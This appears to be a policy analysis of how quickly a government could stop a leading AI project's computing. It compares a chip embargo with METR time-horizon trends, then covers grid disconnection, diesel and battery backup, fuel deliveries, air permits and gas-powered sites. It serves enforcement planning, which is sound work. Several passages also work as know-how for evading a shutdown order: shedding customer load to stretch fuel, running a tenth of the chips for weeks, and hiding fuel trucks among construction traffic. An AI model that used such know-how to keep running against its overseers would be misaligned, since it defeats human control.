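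The best public models in November 2026 had horizons of up to 27 hours. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about tenfold during a 12-month wait, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

An embargo would slow the trend, so 3.3 doublings is an upper estimate for the project under the ban. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, time horizons grow because training compute grows and algorithms improve. Each accounts for about half of the growth, given their estimate for algorithms and Epoch AI's figure of fourfold yearly growth in OpenAI's computing. Freezing the stock of chips would remove the contribution from compute at once and gradually reduce the contribution from algorithms. The project's horizons would then grow perhaps threefold in a year instead of tenfold. Chips in the pipeline would raise that figure, as would any speedup from AI doing the research.

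The estimated doubling time also depends on the period measured. METR (2026) found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and at that pace a year's wait would span only 1.7 doublings. Epoch AI finds that several measures of AI ability began rising faster around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

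METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, a program can check whether they were completed successfully, and the people who set the times had little background on the problem, like a new hire. The horizon doesn't show how long an AI can work unsupervised, and an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do any job for a day. Models did worse on the judgment tasks in METR's November update. For example, METR's staff judged none of the AI evaluations they designed useful, Newsroom America reports.

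Statistical objections to the measure matter little here. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, and the comparison with an embargo needs only the doubling time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that multiplying the horizon by the same factor isn't always the same step in difficulty, since going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But the irregularity lies between 2 and 30 minutes, well below the horizons of current models.

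*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a more serious problem. It compares METR-based estimates of AI time horizons with data on how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The horizon at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If that pattern lasts, a year's delay sets AI back less than 3.3 doublings would suggest, at least for messy research work. The data are less reassuring about hacking, where an AI can often check for itself whether an attack has worked, much as it can in METR's tests.

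A chip embargo's slow start would do little harm if a pause had already stopped the dangerous work. Gan models a pause agreed between two rival countries, in which both freeze their AI's capabilities while their chip stocks keep doubling every six months. The growing stocks make cheating more tempting, because a country that secretly resumes development gets results sooner. In Gan's worked example, the time the trailing country would need to catch up falls from 12 months to under six after two years, and the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. The numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism is plausible, and an embargo on both countries would remove the growth in chips that drives it.

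## What happens in the first minutes after grid power is lost

A data center with full backup keeps computing when its grid supply stops. The uninterruptible power supply (UPS) picks up the load at once, and diesel generators usually take over within about a minute. Disconnecting such a site from the grid therefore doesn't stop its computing in the first few minutes, and how long it can keep running depends mostly on fuel. But some newer AI halls have no backup for their chips, so their computing would stop almost as soon as grid power was cut.

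### How a site moves onto its own power

When the input fails, a typical server's power supply holds enough energy to keep the server running for roughly one cycle of the US grid's alternating current, which is about 17 milliseconds at 60 cycles a second. The UPS has to take over within that time. In many designs the computers always draw power through the UPS, so there is no gap. Other designs switch to the battery in a few milliseconds.

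NERC's *Incident Review*, a study of a 2024 event in which many data centers left the grid at the same time, describes the main designs of uninterruptible power supply (UPS). A centralized UPS serves 2 to 5 megawatts of equipment from a battery bank. A decentralized design puts a small UPS of 3 to 4 kilowatts in each rack. A diesel rotary UPS uses a spinning flywheel instead of a battery, and before the flywheel runs down, a clutch connects it to a diesel engine.

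When grid power fails, control equipment typically waits a few seconds in case it returns, then starts the generators. A well-maintained diesel generator usually reaches full speed in about 10 seconds, and a large site can often move its whole load onto its generators within a minute. Batteries commonly hold several minutes of energy, which leaves time to try again if a generator doesn't start.

Cooling is the weak point. Chillers draw too much power for most UPS systems and can take several minutes to return to full output after the generators start. Racks of AI chips heat up quickly, so a site needs a reserve of cold water to cool them until the chillers recover.

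Most grid disturbances last only milliseconds. A battery UPS then returns the load to the grid automatically, but a diesel rotary system usually stays on its engine until someone switches it back. NERC found that equipment at some data centers counts voltage dips and moves the whole site to backup power after a set number within a set time, typically three in a minute. The site then stays on backup power until staff reconnect it by hand. After a disconnection order, grid voltage wouldn't return, so all these designs would end up running on engines.

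### Three mass transfers in Virginia

Northern Virginia has the largest cluster of data centers in the world. Three times between July 2024 and July 2026, large groups of them disconnected from the grid without warning.

On the evening of July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a power line from surges, failed on a 230,000-volt line. Automatic equipment disconnected the line within a few cycles, then re-energized it several times because many faults are brief, such as a branch touching a wire. This fault was permanent, so the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40% of normal six times in 82 seconds. At the third dip, about 16 seconds after the first, some 1,260 MW of data center demand disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. NERC found that customers' own equipment had disconnected the entire load lost in the event, about 1,500 MW, mostly because it was set to disconnect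 after repeated voltage dips.

A similar transfer of about 1,500 MW followed in the same area on February 17, 2025, according to PJM.

The transfer of July 22, 2026 was more than twice as large. At 7:56 a.m., a wire pulled loose from its fitting on a 230,000-volt line owned by Dominion Energy, the local utility. PJM and Dominion preliminarily attribute the failure to overheating caused by badly tightened bolts (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). The line's protection worked as designed and cleared the fault in two to three cycles. It then repeatedly tried to restore the line, and each attempt created a new fault.

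At 7:56:33, 24 seconds after the first fault, 2,970 MW of data center demand left the grid. The loss raised the voltage, which according to PJM caused more data centers to transfer to backup power, and another 1,099 MW left at 7:57:40. Demand across PJM's region fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, about 3.8%.

PJM had almost 4,000 MW more generation than it needed, and its control room operators told power plants to cut their output. PJM brought the imbalance back within permitted limits in nine minutes, while the standard allows 30. Dominion's operators and automatic equipment lowered the voltage. The data centers' operators moved their load back to the grid within 30 minutes, and there was no blackout.

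The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW and Dominion at 3,869 MW. Sites that returned to the grid between the waves could explain the difference. The timing is also unresolved, because PJM's demand figures reach their lowest point at 7:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's time for the second wave. Dominion's log also shows two more failed attempts to restore the line in the 15 seconds before that wave, so new voltage dips may have contributed to it along with the high voltage.

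PJM thinks the data centers were too sensitive. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said they should have stayed connected through a fault that the grid's protection had cleared normally. The dip-counting scheme NERC described would fit the timing of the first wave, which followed several dips, but PJM and Dominion had not confirmed it as the cause.

### What carries over to an ordered cut

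The equipment that moved these data centers to backup power would also respond if a utility opened a site's breakers, although in this case nobody ordered the transfers and the utility didn't disconnect the data centers. Thousands of megawatts of data centers can make the switch within about two minutes without warning, so a government shouldn't expect to halt a similar site by surprise with a disconnection order.

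The evidence that computing continued is good but indirect. PJM and Dominion measured demand on the grid, not the servers' work, and some servers may have failed during the switch. But in the 2024 case, the owners told NERC that they had moved their load to backup systems, and it ran there for hours.

In the July 2026 transfer, PJM lost about three times as much demand as the New Carlisle campus would need at full power, within about two minutes and without a blackout. A utility would therefore struggle to justify refusing to disconnect one such campus on the grounds that the loss would bring down the eastern grid, although it might still have to deal with voltage problems nearby.

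During the Virginia transfers most of the grid stayed live, so staff could return to it when they chose. An ordered disconnection would leave them no grid supply to return to, and a generator that broke down an hour later could stop part of the site. Northern Virginia's data centers mostly serve ordinary cloud and internet customers, who pay for continuous service, and an AI training campus may have much less backup. None of the three events showed how long it takes to issue an order and get a utility to carry it out.

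### Why losing a large customer disturbs the grid

Power plants turn heavy rotors, and the speed of those rotors sets the grid's frequency, which is normally 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). When a large customer disappears, the plants for a moment keep producing as much as before. The surplus energy speeds up the rotors and the frequency rises. Before any controls respond, it rises at this rate:

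rise in frequency (Hz per second) = 60 × lost demand (MW) ÷ (2 × energy stored in the rotors, in megawatt-seconds)

If a grid's rotors store 200,000 megawatt-seconds of energy and it loses 3,200 MW of demand, its frequency would start rising at 0.48 Hz per second. Automatic governors at the power plants then reduce the flow of steam, gas or water to the turbines. If the frequency rises too far before the governors correct it, plants start disconnecting to avoid damage, which can leave the grid short of power.

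A small grid has less stored energy and fewer plants to absorb the surplus. In December 2022, the Texas grid lost about 1,600 MW of demand after faults in West Texas, mostly from customers other than data centers. *ERCOT Perspective on Large Load Modeling Needs* (Conto, 2025) reports that the frequency reached 60.235 Hz. The table compares that event with two of the Virginia transfers. The recovery time for July 2026 comes from the company Ting Labs, which measured the disturbance with its 1.4 million electrical sensors.

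| Event | Demand lost | Highest frequency | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Texas, December 2022 | about 1,600 MW | 60.235 Hz | 12.5 minutes |
| Virginia, July 2024 | about 1,500 MW | 60.047 Hz | about 4 minutes |
| Virginia, July 2026 | about 3,800 MW | 60.092 Hz | about 10 minutes |

Per megawatt, the Texas event moved the frequency roughly five times as far as the PJM event did. Texas has its own grid with few links to others, while PJM belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, a network that covers most of the eastern US and Canada. That connection helped PJM in July 2026, when the measured power flowing out to its neighbors rose from about 2,100 to 5,300 MW in 30 seconds.

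Voltage also rises, mainly near the lost demand. Heavy power flows lower the voltage along a line, so utilities install capacitor banks to raise it. When the demand disappears, the capacitors and the lightly loaded lines push the voltage too high, and operators have to switch the capacitors off. In July 2024 the voltage reached 107% of normal. Operators had to bring it down, but it didn't threaten the grid's reliability.

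A sudden loss of large customers can also overload power lines. If an area has both large customers and power plants and the customers disconnect, the plants' output has to leave the area over lines that may already be near their limits. ESIG's *Engaging with Large Loads* reports that ERCOT has lowered the permitted flow on some groups of lines in case this happens, which in effect makes it limit the output of plants that send power over those lines.

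### How much a grid can lose at once

ERCOT's grid in Texas can lose up to 3,200 MW of demand in one disturbance and keep its frequency stable, according to ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026). An earlier ERCOT planning study (2025) assumed 2,600 MW.

Texas has already approved enough data centers to exceed that limit. Cheng (2026), in *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads*, simulated short circuits at 147 points on the grid and found four groups of large customers, each of which could disconnect together. Losing any one group would cut demand by 5,438 to 5,957 MW. The simulation assumed that every customer was using all its approved power, but in June 2026 each group was using less than 3,200 MW. If their use rises, ERCOT may have to restrict it.

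A campus the size of New Carlisle would need about 1,240 MW at full power. Going by the 3,200 MW limit alone, Texas could lose two such campuses at once, but not three. Cutting power to one site is therefore much less risky for the grid than cutting power to every large AI data center in a state, though even one site could cause trouble if the local lines were weak. The limit also covers everything that disconnects in the same disturbance, and the second wave in Virginia suggests that high voltage from one loss can make other data centers disconnect.

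Plants already running at their minimum output can't reduce it further, according to POWER Magazine. They are more likely to be at that minimum on a mild night, when demand is low, than on a summer afternoon.

Grid operators therefore have good reason to prefer a staged cut. If a utility removed 1,200 MW in six equal steps five minutes apart, the last step would come 25 minutes after the first. Power plants could reduce their output to match, and operators could adjust the voltage before each step. The 25-minute delay would be small compared with the days that diesel might last or the months that a chip embargo takes.

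PJM's emergency procedures already include some notice. During a heat wave on July 2, 2026, it warned large customers that it might require them to be ready to switch to backup generators within 15 minutes. ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in part of PJM's region, reports that PJM didn't use the measure.

Advance notice would also help the data center, because its staff could start the generators before losing the grid, fix any that failed and save the state of a training run. A government that feared what a project might do with half an hour's warning could choose an abrupt cut and accept the disturbance to the grid. The July 2026 transfer suggests that the disturbance from cutting off a single site on the eastern grid would be manageable.

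### New rules to keep data centers connected

Regulators have focused on preventing data centers from accidentally disconnecting from the grid. The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026) quotes Mark Christie, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the interstate grid. He warned that "the system is now at risk of being crashed from the load side."

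The main remedy is a ride-through rule, which requires a customer's equipment to stay connected, or reconnect quickly, when voltage or frequency briefly moves outside its normal range. Grid operators have applied such rules to wind and solar farms, which also tended to disconnect during minor faults.

On July 16, 2026, six days before the largest transfer, FERC (2026) ordered NERC to submit reliability standards for "computational loads", which include data centers and cryptocurrency mines, by the end of the year. NERC's draft standards passed their final industry ballot in October. They apply to sites that use at least 50 MW and connect at 100,000 volts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

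Under NERC's first set of draft rules, as PJM described them in August, owners and operators of large sites would have to register with NERC. Utilities would set requirements for connecting the sites, and grid planners would specify what technical data they need, including how a site disconnects and recovers during a disturbance. NERC left minimum ride-through requirements for 2027.

On November 16, PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve voltage and frequency ride-through requirements for computational loads of 50 megawatts or more, starting on January 16, 2027. New sites would have to comply before they could operate, and existing ones would have at least a year. PJM says compliance would have reduced the effect of the July transfer. It already serves about 10 gigawatts of such loads and forecasts up to 30 gigawatts more by 2030.

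Ireland's grid operators have proposed a ride-through rule that would let a data center move to backup power during a voltage dip, but would generally require it to return at least 90% of its demand to the grid within 500 milliseconds of the voltage recovering. A system that waits for staff to reconnect it by hand couldn't meet that deadline. Irish regulators are still considering the rule, according to Owens, who founded a data service on energy and AI.

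None of this would make a disconnection order stop a site's chips sooner. Ride-through rules cover brief disturbances, and a site that followed them would still start its generators if the utility cut its power permanently. NERC's registration rules might help a little more, because an official drafting an order would know who runs the site and have access to better data on how its equipment responds.

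### AI halls without backup for their chips

According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the company chose a site near Atlanta with very reliable grid power for its Fairwater data center, so it could leave out on-site generation, uninterruptible power supplies and duplicate power feeds for the AI chips. This saved money and construction time. Microsoft says the site can achieve 99.99% availability, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year, at the cost of 99.9% availability (nearly nine hours).

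Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the site has 321 MW of IT power and computing power equivalent to about 374,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

Once the utility opened the breakers, those chips would run for perhaps a few hundredths of a second on the energy in their power supplies. Microsoft uses on-site energy storage to smooth out swings in the site's demand, and this might carry some of the load briefly, but the company doesn't present it as backup. The speed of a cutoff would therefore depend mainly on how long it took to issue the order and carry it out. At a site like this, a disconnection order could stop the chips within minutes of reaching the utility, while a chip embargo might take a year or more to have the same effect.

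Microsoft's description covers the AI chips, and the company may have backup power for other equipment, such as storage and networking. It could also add generators if it came to expect disconnection orders. New Carlisle, which is more than three times as large by IT power, already has diesel generators, so a government can't assume that a leading project's main site will lack them.

An abrupt stop costs a training run fairly little, because the run can restart from its last saved point, or checkpoint:

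average time lost = half the interval between checkpoints + restart time

Large training runs save often because they break down often. Saving too rarely wastes work when something fails, but saving too often wastes time on saving. A standard approximation for the best interval is

interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

Meta's OPT-175B training run restarted about once every 14 hours. At that rate, if saving progress took one minute, the best interval between saves would be about 41 minutes, and an unexpected stop would erase about 20 minutes of work on average. For a site with Fairwater's computing power, that is about 125,000 H100-hours, worth some $250,000 at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. Restarting would add to this loss, and a few machines might not come back on. A full day without power would lose about 70 times as much computing time, so the damage to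 a project depends almost entirely on how long the power stays off.

A power loss at one site can also disrupt work at others. Microsoft links its Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin, and its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites that can work on a single training job. If the Georgia chips stopped during such a job, the Wisconsin chips might have to go back to the last checkpoint or wait for engineers to restart the job without Georgia.

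## How long batteries and stored fuel keep a site running

A grid-connected data center whose diesel engines can carry its full load usually has enough fuel on site for one to three days. Batteries add minutes or, at a few sites, a couple of hours. Fuel deliveries can keep the site running indefinitely. Running fewer chips can also make the fuel last longer, but it reduces the amount of computing the site can do.

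### The formula

As before, dividing a site's stored energy by its load gives its running time:

running time (hours) = usable stored energy (megawatt-hours) ÷ load (megawatts)

"Usable" matters because tanks aren't always full and pumps can't draw out the last of the fuel. For diesel, the stored energy depends on how much electricity an engine gets from each gallon:

stored energy (megawatt-hours) = gallons × kilowatt-hours per gallon ÷ 1,000

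### Batteries

Tesla's *Battery Storage Applications at Data Centers* (2025), a presentation to an ERCOT working group, describes the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) as a five-minute battery. At a 1 GW site, that battery would hold about 83 megawatt-hours and hardly delay a shutdown.

Larger batteries last for hours. Tesla's Megapack 2 XL delivers 2 MW and stores 4 megawatt-hours, so it can run for two hours at full output. The company's factory in Austin, Texas, has a 130 MW data center backed up by 260 megawatt-hours of Megapacks, enough to run it for two hours at full load.

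Colossus, the AI cluster that xAI built in Memphis, has large batteries mainly to smooth swings in its power demand rather than to keep it running through an outage. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, says Colossus uses Tesla's Megapack batteries to handle the swings that AI training causes, which can reach tens of megawatts. Tesla says the batteries there smooth those swings and also provide demand response, which means drawing less from the grid on request. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* describes 150 MW of Megapacks as backup for outages, but Tesla's account is probably more reliable because Tesla makes the batteries.

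Colossus's batteries wouldn't keep it running for long. Tesla put the cluster's size at about 250 MW. If the 150 MW of Megapacks were fully charged two-hour units, they could power 60% of the cluster for two hours. But they probably wouldn't be full when the power was cut, because a battery that smooths demand has to be able to charge as well as discharge.

Batteries that smooth out a site's power demand may still help it survive a longer cut. Tesla warns that swings in AI demand can make on-site generators oscillate beyond their specifications. A site without batteries could keep its demand steady by giving idle chips extra work, as Microsoft does at Fairwater, but on backup power that would waste diesel.

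Batteries alone are an expensive way to get through several days. Running 1 GW for 48 hours takes 48,000 megawatt-hours, or 12,000 of Tesla's Megapack batteries, which would cover about 120 acres at the density Tesla gives. Tesla says its batteries can compete with diesel on cost for up to about 16 hours of backup. Its comparison assumes that the site draws half the batteries' rated power and that a tax credit covers half the purchase price.

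### How much diesel a large site burns

A diesel generator produces about 14 kilowatt-hours of electricity per gallon. Caterpillar's *3516E Diesel Generator Sets* data sheet lists fuel use of 194.3 gallons an hour at 2,750 kilowatts, or 14.2 kilowatt-hours per gallon. A 3,000-kilowatt generator in Cummins' *Generator Set Data Sheet* (2023) gets 14.3 at full load and 12.3 at a quarter of full load, with a tolerance of 10% either way. A more efficient Cummins model gets 15.2, according to Cummins' *Generator set data sheet* (2023).

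At 14 kilowatt-hours per gallon, the fuel needs are:

| | 100 MW site | 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel burned per hour | 7,100 gallons | 71,000 gallons |
| Fuel for 48 hours | 343,000 gallons | 3.4 million gallons |
| 9,000-gallon trucks for steady resupply | 19 a day | 190 a day, or eight an hour |

Under the range of efficiency figures above, the 1 GW site would burn between about 66,000 and 81,000 gallons an hour. Enchanted Rock's *The Diesel Dilemma Series* gives 1.7 million gallons for 48 hours at 500 MW, which agrees with the table. The company is arguing against diesel, so it has a reason to overstate the number, but its arithmetic is correct.

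### How much fuel sites actually keep

The engines can run for as long as they have fuel and maintenance. The Uptime Institute certifies data centers in four tiers of reliability, and its standard for the top two requires engines that can carry the required load with no limit on consecutive hours, according to Caterpillar's *Application of Cat® Generator Sets in Tier III and Tier IV* (2013). Caterpillar now sells engines with a data center rating, and its *3516C 60 Hz Prime DCP 2250 ekW Spec Sheet* (2025) describes their output as available for unlimited time.

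Rules of thumb for stored fuel vary. Western Global, which sells tanks, suggests keeping enough for 48 hours. *Data Center Uptime Matters*, by the generator dealer Swift Equipment Solutions, says most sites in the top two tiers can run for at least 72 to 96 hours on their own fuel. Both companies benefit when customers want more storage.

Air permits are firmer evidence because they list a site's engines and tanks. The Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Notice of Decision* (2025) approved 234 main backup engines for Amazon at New Carlisle, each producing 2,750 kilowatts and each with its own 6,500-gallon tank. Nine bulk tanks hold another 12,000 gallons each. Google's permit for its site in Fort Wayne, Indiana, allows 174 engines with a combined capacity of about 525 MW and 1,074,000 gallons of storage, according to *Petition to Object to Title V Operating Permit No. T003-47378-00530*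 (Koczan, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026). The petitioners live near the site and want federal regulators to object to the permit. Microsoft proposed 128 engines and storage for up to 1.8 million gallons for a group of data centers near Cheyenne, Wyoming, WyoFile reported.

| Site | Engine capacity | Fuel storage | Running time at full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, New Carlisle (first phase) | 644 MW | 1.63 million gallons | 35 hours |
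| Google, Fort Wayne | 525 MW | 1.07 million gallons | 29 hours |
| Microsoft, Cheyenne (proposed) | 350–385 MW (assumed) | 1.8 million gallons | 65–72 hours |

The Cheyenne row assumes engines of 2.75 to 3 MW, like those at the two Indiana sites. All the times assume full tanks. If the tanks were 90% full, New Carlisle's time would fall from 35 hours to about 32.

However, a site rarely needs full output from every engine. Meier and colleagues put the baseline demand of AI training at 60 to 70% of peak. At that level, the first phase of New Carlisle could run for about 50 to 59 hours, or somewhat less allowing for bursts of higher demand.

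The diesel generators at New Carlisle also seem able to power the whole campus. Global Energy Monitor's *Project Rainier power station* lists 1,308 MW of backup diesel capacity operating there, slightly more than the roughly 1,240 MW the campus would need at full power. Amazon plans to add another 1,124.5 MW as the campus grows. It has applied for permits for 911 generators across its two campuses in the town, according to ABC57's *The Real Story*.

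In July 2026, a small off-grid data center in Virginia ran on its diesel generators for 24 hours while its gas turbines were out of action, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026).

### Stretching the fuel

An operator can make its fuel last longer by switching off some of the site's work. If half of the load comes from other cloud customers, dropping their work roughly doubles the running time without slowing the AI project. A project with a campus to itself could stop serving its paying users and keep its research chips running. In both cases the site's total computing would halve, but the work the government was worried about could continue at full speed.

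Cutting the load further makes the fuel last much longer. A 1 GW site with 2.5 million gallons of fuel can run for 35 hours at full load. At a tenth of that load, it burns about 7,100 gallons an hour and can run for 350 hours, or about two weeks. A tenth of New Carlisle's computing power in October 2026 would equal about 82,000 H100 chips, enough to keep using existing models or to train a smaller one. But the cutoff would already have stopped nine-tenths of the site's computing.

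Keeping the site running for two weeks would take some planning. Engines burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour at low load, so the operator would do better to shut most of them down and run the rest close to full output. If each engine has its own tank, as at New Carlisle, staff would then have to move fuel between tanks or move the computing from one block of chips to the next as each tank emptied. Lighting, networks and some of the cooling have to stay on however few chips are running, so a tenth of the power would support slightly less than a tenth of the chips.

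Deliveries can extend the time without any loss of computing:

running time (hours) = gallons in the tanks ÷ (gallons burned per hour − gallons delivered per hour)

If four fuel trucks an hour reached the same 1 GW site while it ran at full load, they would replace about half the fuel it burned and extend its runtime from 35 hours to about 71. With eight trucks an hour, the site could run until its engines needed repair. That's a lot of traffic for one campus, and at New Carlisle drivers would have to deliver to hundreds of separate tanks, because the bulk tanks hold only about 7% of the first phase's fuel.

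Amazon's plans in North Carolina show that a data center can rely on diesel for months. Duke, the local utility, has agreed to run 57 diesel generators to power an Amazon site for less than a year, until its grid connection is ready, S&P Global reports. Another 592 generators will serve as emergency backup. The 57 engines will supply far less power than a finished campus needs, so they will be much easier to keep fueled than a 1 GW site.

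The cost of fuel probably wouldn't stop a leading project from running on diesel. Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) reports that conflicts in the Middle East had raised US diesel prices by up to 40%. At an illustrative $5 a gallon, running all of New Carlisle on diesel would cost about $11 million a day, while the computing would be worth about $39 million a day at $2 an hour for each H100.

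### Engines that cover only part of a site

A site may have far less backup than its size suggests. Vantage Data Centers (2025) expects the campus it is developing with OpenAI and Oracle at Port Washington, Wisconsin, to provide "close to a gigawatt of AI capacity" when it is complete in 2028. The Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources' *Port Washington Data Center Proposal* lists 45 diesel generators totaling 87 MW, which could power less than a tenth of the finished campus. Unless Vantage adds other backup, a disconnection order would stop most of the chips at once.

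Fairwater is the extreme case because it has no backup for its AI chips. The site may also be bigger than the 321 MW mentioned earlier, since Epoch AI estimated its IT power at 636 MW in July 2026. Other operators are keeping backup power but replacing diesel. Oracle (2025) plans to use gas turbines for backup at Abilene, Texas, so we can't estimate how long that site could keep running from the size of a diesel tank.

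Engines that fail to start would usually reduce a site's power rather than shut it down. If each of New Carlisle's 234 first-phase engines had a 1% chance of failing to start, there would be only about a 10% chance that all of them started. But on average two or three would fail, taking away about 1% of the site's backup power. A fault in shared fuel or control equipment would be more serious, because it could disable many engines together.

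Tanks may also be partly empty when a government orders the power cut. During a heat wave on July 3, 2026, a Digital Realty data center in Ashburn, Virginia, ran its diesel generators to reduce load on the grid under a PJM program, according to Business Insider's *Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center* (2026). If a government cut power just after such a run, the site would have less fuel than its permit suggests.

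### Air-permit limits

Backup engines are dirty, so regulators restrict how much they run. Federal rules allow emergency engines 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance, and up to 50 of those hours can go to certain non-emergency uses, according to Koczan and colleagues. But they set no limit on running the engines during an emergency, according to The Daily Reporter (2026).

State permits can be tighter, because they often cap a site's total emissions or fuel over 12 months. At New Carlisle, the cap that would bind first at full load is 55 tons of volatile organic compounds, which come from unburned fuel. If all 234 first-phase engines were Caterpillars, they would burn about 45,500 gallons an hour, and the permit assumes 0.006 pounds of these compounds per gallon:

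hours allowed = 110,000 pounds ÷ (45,500 gallons per hour × 0.006 pounds per gallon) ≈ 400

The permit's assumed pollution per gallon is twice as high for Cummins engines, which would halve the result to about 200 hours. The caps therefore allow roughly 8 to 17 days at full load, minus any time already used that year. The tanks hold 35 hours of fuel, so the permit would matter only if the site kept getting deliveries.

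A draft permit at Port Washington limited all the generators together to 324,000 gallons of fuel a year, which the environmental group Clean Wisconsin (2026) supported. At 87 MW, that fuel would last about 52 hours, which is closer to the length of a real cutoff.

Generators can physically keep running past a permit limit, and enforcement is slow. Amazon totals its emissions at New Carlisle at the end of each month and reports them every quarter, so the regulator might not learn of a breach until weeks later. The permit gives Amazon a legal defense for breaches in an emergency if it meets certain conditions, and lawyers could argue about whether a government's disconnection order counts as an emergency. In June 2026, Indiana's regulator found that Amazon had broken its air permits at New Carlisle, partly by installing two generators larger than approved, but it took no legal action (WVPE,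 2026).

Companies can also ask for different fuel and emission limits. In April 2026, Wisconsin held a hearing on changing the limits for Microsoft's data centers at Mount Pleasant (Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources, *Notice Of Public Hearing*, 2026). A company that expected a long cutoff could apply well in advance.

### Stopping the deliveries

A lawful order telling fuel suppliers to stop deliveries would be more effective than waiting for the site to reach its air-permit limit. The site could still burn the fuel in its tanks, but instead of running indefinitely it would have to stop within days, or within a couple of weeks at a tenth of its load.

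The order to stop fuel deliveries needn't take effect at the moment of disconnection. If a site has 35 hours of fuel, officials have most of that time to reach its suppliers, although every truck that arrives in the meantime adds to the stock. One 9,000-gallon delivery would run a 1 GW site for less than eight minutes at full load, but for more than an hour at a tenth of that load.

Reaching every supplier is harder. A site usually has one utility, but many companies sell diesel, and an operator that lost its usual supplier could try others. An order would therefore have to cover all deliveries to the site, not just those from one company. The 190 trucks a day needed at full load would be hard to hide. Sustaining a tenth of the load would take 19 trucks a day, which would be easier to miss among the other traffic at a large construction site.

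### The likely range

A grid-connected site with engines for its full load could probably run for one to three days without new fuel deliveries, most likely a day and a half to two days. Even three days is short compared with the seven months or more that a chip embargo would probably take to reduce computing.

The lower half of that range is based mostly on disclosed engine and tank capacities in two Indiana permits and fuel rates in manufacturers' data sheets. The three-day end is less reliable because it depends on an assumed engine size at Cheyenne and rules of thumb from companies that sell backup equipment. The biggest unknowns at any site are how full the tanks are, how much of the load the operator would keep running, and how quickly suppliers could deliver fuel. Operators seldom publish this information, so a government that wanted a reliable estimate would have to require them to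 report it before a crisis.

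## Sites that make their own electricity from gas

A disconnection order has no effect on an AI data center that has no grid connection. Such a site still depends on an outside supplier, because most of the plants developers are building run on pipeline gas, and a large site can store very little of it. If the pipeline company closed a valve, a campus with no diesel backup might stop within about an hour, much sooner than a grid-connected site with full diesel tanks. Finding the legal authority to cut off the gas would be harder, because American emergency gas laws cover gas shortages, not how customers use the gas.

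### Why developers build their own plants

Developers build their own power plants mainly because the grid is slow to connect data centers. *Bypassing the Grid* (Thomas, summer 2026 edition), a report by the research firm Cleanview, says a new data center in northern Virginia can wait up to seven years. AEP's Ohio subsidiary made no new data center agreements between March 2023 and July 2025. In Texas, the connection queue for large customers grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025.

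A year's delay costs an AI data center more than building its own power plant. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a plant for a 1 GW site costs about $5 billion. They also estimate that an AI company can earn up to $100 billion a year from selling the output of its models at a site that size, which would repay the plant in about 20 days. Thomas uses a much lower figure of $10 to $12 billion a year, which is closer to what a data center earns by renting out its computing. At that rate, repaying the plant would take five or six months. On either estimate, a developer can afford an inefficient plant if it starts up a year sooner.

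So owners build these plants to get power quickly, and protection against a disconnection order is a side effect. Many owners still want a grid connection when they can get one, and some grid rules reward them for bringing their own generation.

### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

A gas turbine burns gas to spin a shaft, much as a jet engine does. The largest produce about 400 MW each, but their makers are sold out years ahead, so developers buy smaller turbines, often adapted from aircraft engines. GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, says it can install a trailer-mounted 35 MW turbine in 14 days.

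Piston engines are smaller still, at about 0.5 to 20 MW each, so a large site needs hundreds. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500. Some of these engines can go from zero to full load in about seven seconds.

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They emit far less air pollution than turbines or engines, which makes permits easier to get. Bloom Energy has nearly all the fuel cell orders for data centers.

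A site with many small generators can keep running when a few break down. Breakdowns are a real problem; Malik reports cracks in the gas turbines at xAI's Colossus and broken cranks on small gas engines at other data centers. Having many generators doesn't protect a site from a gas cutoff, because they all use the same fuel.

### What a grid cut does to each kind of site

Some planned sites, including the Monarch campus in West Virginia and Joule's campus in Utah, would make all their own power and have no utility connection, so a grid cut wouldn't affect them.

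Other sites run on gas and keep the grid in reserve. Holbrook and colleagues describe projects whose own plants are expected to deliver power 99 or 99.9% of the time, with a grid connection raising that to 99.9 or 99.99%. If a site's expected availability is 99% alone and 99.9% with the grid, a disconnection order would raise its expected downtime from about 9 hours a year to about 88, and its chips would run normally the rest of the time.

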